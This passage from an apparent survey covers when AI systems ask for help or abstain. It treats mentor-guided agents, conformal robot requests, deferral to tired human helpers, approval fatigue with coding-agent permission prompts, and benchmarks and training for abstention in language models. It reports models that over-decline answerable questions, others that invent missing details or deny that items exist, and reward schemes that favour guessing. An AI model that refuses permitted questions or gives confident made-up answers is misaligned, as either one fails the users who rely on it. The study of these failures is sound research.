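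Their solution is a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current state. The agent also has to apply this advice to similar states, or it would need to ask every time. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and m(s) the mentor's action in that state. The assumption, called local generalisation, is that

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

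for some constant L. In other words, following advice from a similar state s′ is almost as safe as following the mentor's advice for s. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.01, the chance of catastrophe differs by at most half a percentage point.

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's answers, to propose an action.
2. Among the unfamiliar states in which it previously asked for help, it finds the nearest one where the mentor chose that action.
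3. If this state is more than ε away, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks the mentor for help at random times, to keep training the algorithm that proposes actions. That algorithm can be wrong, but the agent follows a proposal only if the mentor took the same action in a state within ε of the current one, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk.

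The agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero as the planned number of steps T grows. It may seem odd that the total risk can fall over a longer run. This happens because the designers choose ε according to T, so an agent with a longer run ahead of it is more cautious from the start. If n numbers describe each state, both bounds shrink roughly in proportion to

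T^(−1/(2n+2))

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For a million steps, this is about 3% when n is 1, 10% when n is 2 and 53% when n is 10. With ten numbers, reducing it to 10% would take 10²² steps. The agent therefore becomes self-sufficient in theory, but extremely slowly unless its situation is very simple. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

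The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe, while the 2025 paper also covers reward. The 2025 paper compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that ends up in "Hell" is penalised for every step it spends there. The average gap per step between the two rewards goes to zero at the same rate as before. The guarantee is always relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too.

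A mentor and local generalisation are enough only if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor for help falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

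The agent also needs an accurate measure of similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. The agent would then reuse the wrong advice without asking, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The same could happen in CoinRun if the agent measured similarity using features that left out the coin. A measure that exaggerates irrelevant differences makes the agent ask too often. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that assuming an accurate measure is comparable to assuming a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

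### Requests with a target success rate

A robot can instead set its threshold for asking from a sample of tasks. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot proceeds as follows:

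1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability exceeds a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

The developers set the threshold using conformal prediction. They collect about 400 scenarios, label the right option in each, and choose a threshold that slightly more than the target share of right options, such as 85%, would pass. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest probability that the model gave to a right option at any step. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the collected scenarios, the robot completes at least the target share of them.

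This guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. When Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. In a kitchen test, they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards certain answer letters. Calibration kept the share of correct plans at 87% by making the robot ask in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

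The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the objects accurately, and that the robot can carry out its plans. In the kitchen test with the original model, the plan was right 87% of the time but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out its plans. Their robot samples ten possible sequences of movements, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then compares these descriptions with the instruction and has "none of the above" as an extra option. If the conformal set contains one outcome, the robot goes ahead. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the user meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide its arm and learns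 from the corrections.

The model's probabilities were too confident when all the samples were alike. For example, a user might ask for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten samples might put it in the right-hand hole. The model would choose that hole, ignoring the possibility that the user is left-handed. The researchers therefore have the model list the possible meanings θ first, then calculate

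P(option) = Σ_θ P(option | θ) × P(θ | instruction)

If the model assigns a 10% chance to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" now gets about 10% of the probability. Prompting the model to reason step by step instead often led it to classify almost every case as ambiguous, so the robot asked a question nearly every time.

In a task where a robot put a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. These figures count each question as one step, so the advantage depends on questions taking little effort to answer. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) compares conformal requests with a planner that weighs the information each question or action would provide against the effort it requires.

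Conformal requests have the same weakness under shift as other conformal methods. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures. When the calibration data left out runs that started in one half of a room, the miss rate rose as such runs became more common in the test data. When those runs made up a quarter of the calibration data, the miss rate stayed near 5% however common they were in the test data. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), conformal monitors missed their 90% coverage target in nearly all cases, including monitors designed to tolerate a limited shift. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the operator's behaviour among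 the ordinary causes of such shifts.

### What requests cost

Requests can arrive faster than people can answer them, especially when many copies of a system meet the same unfamiliar situation. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours and each answer takes a minute. Two people can handle those requests, but if a blackout makes every car ask six times an hour, the company needs 100 people. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports.

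Helpers also become less accurate as they handle more cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50.

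If the aim is simply to be right as often as possible, a system should defer an input x at time t when

P_t(helper is right | x) ≥ P(system's best answer is right | x)

A system that is 78% likely to be right about a case should defer to a helper who is right 83% of the time, but not once fatigue has reduced the helper's accuracy to 72%. Mou and colleagues estimate the helper's current reliability from whether the helper's recent answers proved correct, which the system can learn only for cases it deferred. Zhang and colleagues instead track how many cases the helper has already handled, and train the system to keep the total within a limit so that it can save the helper's attention for harder cases later.

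Both methods did better than ones that assume the helper doesn't change, but the tests used simulated helpers. The methods are also harder to apply to unfamiliar inputs, because a system that is overconfident about them would be unlikely to ask for help.

Frequent requests can turn approval into a habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That could mean that almost all the commands are safe or that people have stopped reading them. A test with dangerous commands helps distinguish these explanations. The blog Hyrax reports that people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.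 Fatigue lowered the rate, but people missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. They may also reject many plans over taste rather than safety, but the contrast suggests that a few substantial questions get more attention than many small ones.

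Users who tire of requests can also switch them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that disables every permission prompt and calls it unsafe in most situations. An overly cautious threshold can therefore lead users to turn off all checks. In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, the default for most individual and team plans.

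Waymo also came under pressure to have its cars ask staff for confirmation less often. IoT Insider quotes the company as saying it set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution". After the blackout, it announced an update to help its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", as O'Kane (2025) reports in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*. The update also gives the cars information about regional power cuts. Waymo can check its records to see how often staff confirmed what a car already planned to do at a dark light. If they nearly always did, it would be reasonable for cars to ask less often there, but those records are little evidence about how often the cars should ask in a different kind of emergency.

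## Language models that learn to abstain

A language model abstains by writing a reply such as "I don't know" or a request for more details, and it has to learn when to do so. Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks a model how much to give the dog. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so a good model would ask how much the dog weighs.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. A question counted as unanswerable if it had no known answer, rested on a false premise, depended on opinion, concerned events after the model's training, left out a necessary detail, or didn't make clear what the user wanted. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical cases.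 Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training, even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented details missing from the question, or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The comparison covers only two models, and the automated judge used to identify abstentions matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

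### Newer models

Many newer models have the same problem. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro asked 27 models about the video game Minecraft. Each model could use passages from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, but 300 of the 1,000 questions were about later additions. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides, when the passages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. The models acknowledged that they lacked the answer to 17% of these 300 questions when given no passages and 56% when given five. When they could search up to two more times, this fell to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

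Thirteen of the models could run with or without reasoning. Without passages, reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. About half of the lost abstentions became denials that the item or feature existed. Models also produced such denials when they had passages. For example, Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item in the game. Thakur and colleagues count a denial as a failure because a model with old information has no basis for ruling out the item's existence. Counting denials as abstentions changes their findings about reasoning. With passages, reasoning had almost no effect on average, because it helped the Qwen3 models and hurt most of the others.

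Whether a model abstains also depends on how the question is worded. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 23 models about invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry". Gemini 3.6 Flash treated only 6.3% of the terms as real when asked whether they existed, but made up a meaning for 41.6% when asked what they meant. This suggests that a model can often recognise an unfamiliar term but still fail to abstain when the question assumes the term is real.

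Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026. Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps a model abstain on invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing about them.

### Why guessing pays

Reinforcement learning often gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.05 for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing is the better policy however small the chance of being right.

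*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect in Minesweeper. A language model had 12 turns to reveal every safe square. Revealing a mine ended the game, but the model could play safely until its turns ran out. When only wins earned a reward, it hit a mine in 17.0% of games. It hit mines much more often in the second half of the game, when a risky move might be the only way to win.

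Giving the model credit for avoiding mines reduced the errors to 6.0% of games and raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues think careful play led to boards that were easier to finish. In their other tests, caution generally led to somewhat fewer successes.

A simple remedy is to score abstention between a right answer and a wrong one:

- right answer: 1
- abstention: c, between 0 and 1
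- wrong answer: 0

This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − c for abstaining, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is greater than c.

### Three routes to abstention

One way to teach a language model to abstain is to fine-tune it on examples of "I don't know". R-Tuning asks the model its training questions, marks the ones beyond its knowledge as questions to decline, and trains it on the resulting mix of answers and abstentions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that testing every question first takes a lot of computation, and that the labels apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

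Changing a small part of the training data can greatly affect how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which training examples most influenced a model's tendency to abstain. They used these estimates to select 2.5% of the data and replaced the answers in those examples with abstentions, which made four open models abstain more often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had less effect. Doubling the weight of the selected examples or deleting them had no reliable effect. The main test used the same kind of unanswerable questions that had guided the selection, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect transfers to other kinds.

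Reinforcement learning avoids the need to label questions in advance, because it scores whatever the model writes. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

In the third route, the model always writes an answer, and a separate program withholds it if the estimated confidence in it is below a threshold. One way to estimate confidence is semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. Another is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. Developers train the probe on answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. They can change the threshold without retraining the model.

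In theory, developers can also control how often a model answers by changing the reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning. If TruthRL gave 0.5 for an abstention, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. With −0.5, a 25% chance should be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and tested them on three sets of factual questions. Average coverage was between 55% and 56% with all three rewards, so the choice of reward had little effect on how cautious the models became.

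### When training collapses

An intermediate reward for abstaining can also lead a model to abstain on nearly every problem. Suppose abstention earns 0.4 and a model gets 20% of its training problems right. Answering everything earns 0.2 on average, while abstaining on everything earns 0.4. Ideally, the model would learn to answer only the problems it can solve. But if it first learns to abstain on nearly everything, it rarely attempts a problem, and training has few correct answers to reinforce.

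Arora and colleagues tested an agent in a maze, where it could try to reach a goal or take an easy path to a safe square. With an ordinary training method, the agent stopped going to the safe square when the reward for doing so was 0.1. At 0.2, it had some success but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 or above, it always went to the safe square. A language model trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 0.4 for abstaining also ended up always abstaining.

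They prove that the training signal fades in such cases. If a model chooses one outcome almost every time, the gradient of its expected reward shrinks in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

for each problem. Doubling the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% raises its logarithm by as much as doubling it from 10% to 20%. A rare success therefore still has a strong effect on training.

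This objective is not equivalent to Chow's rule, however. Suppose a model is right with probability p whenever it answers a particular problem. The best policy under the new objective is to answer a share

(1 − c) / (1 − p)

of the time, or always if this is more than 1. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the model should answer 40% of the time, whereas Chow's rule would have it always abstain. So the method prevents collapse partly by rewarding some attempts that the original reward would discourage.

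On the mathematics problems where ordinary training had collapsed, GracefulRL produced a model that solved 21% and abstained on 58%. It must have got the other 21% wrong, so half of its answers were errors. Its average under the original reward was about 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.40 for always abstaining, but a model that solves a fifth of the problems is far more useful than one that never answers.

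Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow five prompts with different degrees of caution. One prompt was to always attempt an answer, and the most cautious was to avoid guessing. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious prompt reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

On most of the problems, the model switched from a wrong answer to an abstention. It solved at most 20.9% of the problems with the first prompt, so it solved at most 17.8% with the cautious one. It must have abstained on at least 73%, and at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. That is a large improvement on the first prompt, with which at least 79% of answers were wrong, but anyone relying on the answers would still need to check them.

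### Better answers or better abstention?

A method that reduces errors may have made the model better at choosing when to abstain, better at answering, or simply more reluctant to answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models:

| Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Right answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
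| 5% | 99% | 0.05% | 4.95% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 72% |

The first model makes far fewer errors and the second gives far more right answers, but a fair comparison of how well they abstain has to give both the same coverage. The second model might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

At a given coverage C, Zhang and colleagues divide selective risk into parts:

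risk = r₀ / C − G_ans − ((1 − C) / C) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate with no abstention. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turns into right ones, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is rejection precision, the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model would have got wrong.

Training can lower a model's selective risk without making it better at choosing when to abstain. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 40 questions, including 34 that it would have got wrong, so its rejection precision is 85%. Training also reduces the errors on the other 60 questions from six to three, so selective risk is 5%. A threshold that rejected 40 of the original model's answers with the same precision would leave six errors, for a selective risk of 10%.

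The real results were similar. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with thresholds on the original model, using three models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL's average rejection precision was 84.3%, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on the probability of the answer's words and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk than either threshold because it answered better. Its average G_ans was 5.1 percentage points.

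They then trained models only to answer accurately and added a threshold afterwards. With a probe to estimate confidence, this method had an average selective risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. It did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, so that advantage was modest and inconsistent. But the results show that a model can perform about as well without learning to abstain, and developers can still adjust its coverage.

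Accuracy training sometimes made a model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially for Llama. Probes stayed more reliable because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after training. They compared the methods only on short factual questions. A probe could also fail on unfamiliar questions, since it learns from answers marked right or wrong on particular kinds of question.

GracefulRL achieved more successes with fewer errors than a threshold on confidence scores that the model had learned to report. It may be better at choosing when to abstain, but the results don't establish that, because Arora and colleagues did not separate the effects of better answering and better abstention, or compare the method with semantic entropy or a probe.

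### Does abstention transfer?

A model that has learned to decline one kind of question may not decline other kinds. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about particular periods, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. Each question came with a document, and the right reply was "No Answer" when the question had no correct answer. They then tested the models on SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, and on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag.

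In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used more varied training data. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on examples from mathematics, medicine, ethics, reading comprehension and other subjects. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. One such question defines x and asks for x² + y without defining y. The model earned some reward for declining unanswerable questions and more for identifying what was missing.

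Thakur and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain. These included Abstain-R1 and Trust-Align, a family of models fine-tuned to base their answers on supplied documents and decline to answer when they can't.

The table shows how often models declined before and after training. For Zhou and colleagues' models, the last column gives the number, not the percentage, of answerable questions declined.

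| Model | Test | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | SQuAD | 83% → 1% | 1,047 → 4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning | SQuAD | 13% → 69% | 19 → 330 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning | MMLU | 7% → 17% | 60 → 92 |
| Abstain-R1 | Abstain-QA | 30% → 40% | 15% → 17% |
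| Abstain-R1 | SelfAware | 82% → 91% | not reported |
| Trust-Align 3B | DeclineCraft | 36% → 89% | 56% after training |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to transfer. After reinforcement learning, their small model declined only 11 of SQuAD's 1,531 unanswerable questions, compared with 1,266 before. But the original model had also declined over a thousand answerable questions, so much of its apparent success came from declining too readily. The abstention that the larger model learned through fine-tuning did transfer to SQuAD, though the model also declined more answerable questions.

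Part of the difference comes from how closely the test resembles the training data. In both SQuAD and the time-related questions, the model must judge whether a supplied text contains an answer. The fine-tuned model improved much less on MMLU, which is less similar. Similarly, Abstain-R1 declined to answer 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, on a test built largely from the same datasets as its fine-tuning examples. On Abstain-QA, which it had not trained on, the rate rose by only 10 points.

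That smaller gain still reflects a better ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones. On Abstain-QA, the model declined a larger share of unanswerable questions than of answerable ones, and the gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The SelfAware result is weaker evidence, because a model could also reach 91% by declining almost every question, and Liang and colleagues don't report how often the model declined the answerable ones.

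The reward can explain much of the small model's failure. Zhou and colleagues gave up to 2 points for a right answer, 1 for correctly replying "No Answer" and nothing for declining an answerable question. In the easier set of time-related questions, only 12.4% were unanswerable. A model that couldn't tell which ones would average 0.124 points per question by always abstaining, and it would earn more by always answering if it got just over 6% of the questions right. Partial credit for answers that shared words with the right one further raised the reward for answering.

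When the researchers raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50%, the model began to abstain on everything. Under the same reward, always abstaining would earn 0.5, and always answering would earn more only if the model were right on more than half of the answerable questions. So the same reward can encourage constant guessing or constant abstention, depending on the mixture of questions.

Abstain-R1's reward subtracts a point for declining an answerable question. On the researchers' own test, the model declined 20% of answerable questions with this penalty and 36% without it. But a wrong answer to an answerable question earns zero, so guessing still earns more than declining when the model can tell that a question has an answer but can't determine what it is.

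GracefulRL rewards abstention on any problem the model would otherwise get wrong, so the model can learn to recognise its own limits. Abstain-R1 instead learns to recognise defects in the question. A model that is good at one of these skills may be bad at the other. The Minecraft questions about new items require a model to recognise its own limits, because each question has an answer that the model has no way to know.

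Judging transfer also requires measuring how often a model attempts answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B declined 89% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Missing documents explain little of this low attempt rate, because the search returned the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions. The larger Gemma 4 31B, which had no special training for abstention, declined 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones.

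Abstain-R1 and another Trust-Align model also declined more unanswerable questions than their original models but attempted fewer answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training made all three models more cautious but did not improve the trade-off between caution and coverage. This result is less favourable to Abstain-R1 than its developers' own results, though the Minecraft test also changed the model's prompt format.

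Arora and colleagues found evidence of transfer on *AbstentionBench*. They had trained their model only on mathematics, but the cautious prompts also made it decline more questions in subjects such as history, medicine and geography. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that are correct, rose from 0.47 with a mildly cautious prompt to 0.68 with the most cautious one. An ordinary model of similar size scored 0.59.

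Some of this gain could come from abstaining more often rather than more accurately. If half the questions in a test call for abstention, a model that always abstains has an F1 of 0.67. Arora and colleagues describe the result only as hints of generalisation, which seems right, but it shows that the prompts kept their intended effect outside mathematics.

Training on reasons might help a model extend abstention to new subjects, as it helped Claude models extend good behaviour to new situations. Abstain-R1's extra reward for identifying what is missing is a step towards such training. When Liang and colleagues removed this reward, refusals of unanswerable questions on their own test fell only from 68.1% to 64.5%. They did not repeat this comparison on the unseen tests, so it is unclear whether learning to explain an abstention helps a model abstain on new subjects.

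### Abstention from examples in a prompt

A few examples in a prompt can also make a model abstain. Liang and colleagues gave ordinary Qwen2.5 models five worked examples, four with answerable questions and one with an unanswerable question.

| Model size (parameters) | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Missing information identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9% → 59% | 19% → 23% | 1% → 44% |
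| 7 billion | 47% → 46% | 13% → 13% | 2% → 37% |
| 32 billion | 57% → 66% | 12% → 15% | 31% → 60% |

The last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined and correctly identified what was missing. One unanswerable example was enough to trigger this behaviour. The smallest model improved greatly without further training, so it could apparently already recognise many unanswerable questions but didn't decline them in the required form. The 7-billion-parameter model declined no more often than before, but it became much better at explaining why it declined.

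These examples explicitly demonstrated abstention, but most prompts that convey a task by examples show only inputs with their correct labels. The model then has to detect on its own when the examples fit several tasks or when a new input fits none of the labels. Liang and colleagues did not test this. The earlier experiment, in which a text's sentiment and topic predicted the label equally well, measured which rule a model followed but not whether it detected that both rules fit.

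A direct test could use the same kind of prompt and let the model ask which rule the user meant. It would need both texts on which the rules disagree and texts on which they agree, where the model should answer without asking. To test for missing labels, the researchers could add an input such as a selfie to a prompt that shows only pizza, sushi and salad. They would also need unusual pizzas, to check that the model had not just become reluctant to answer.
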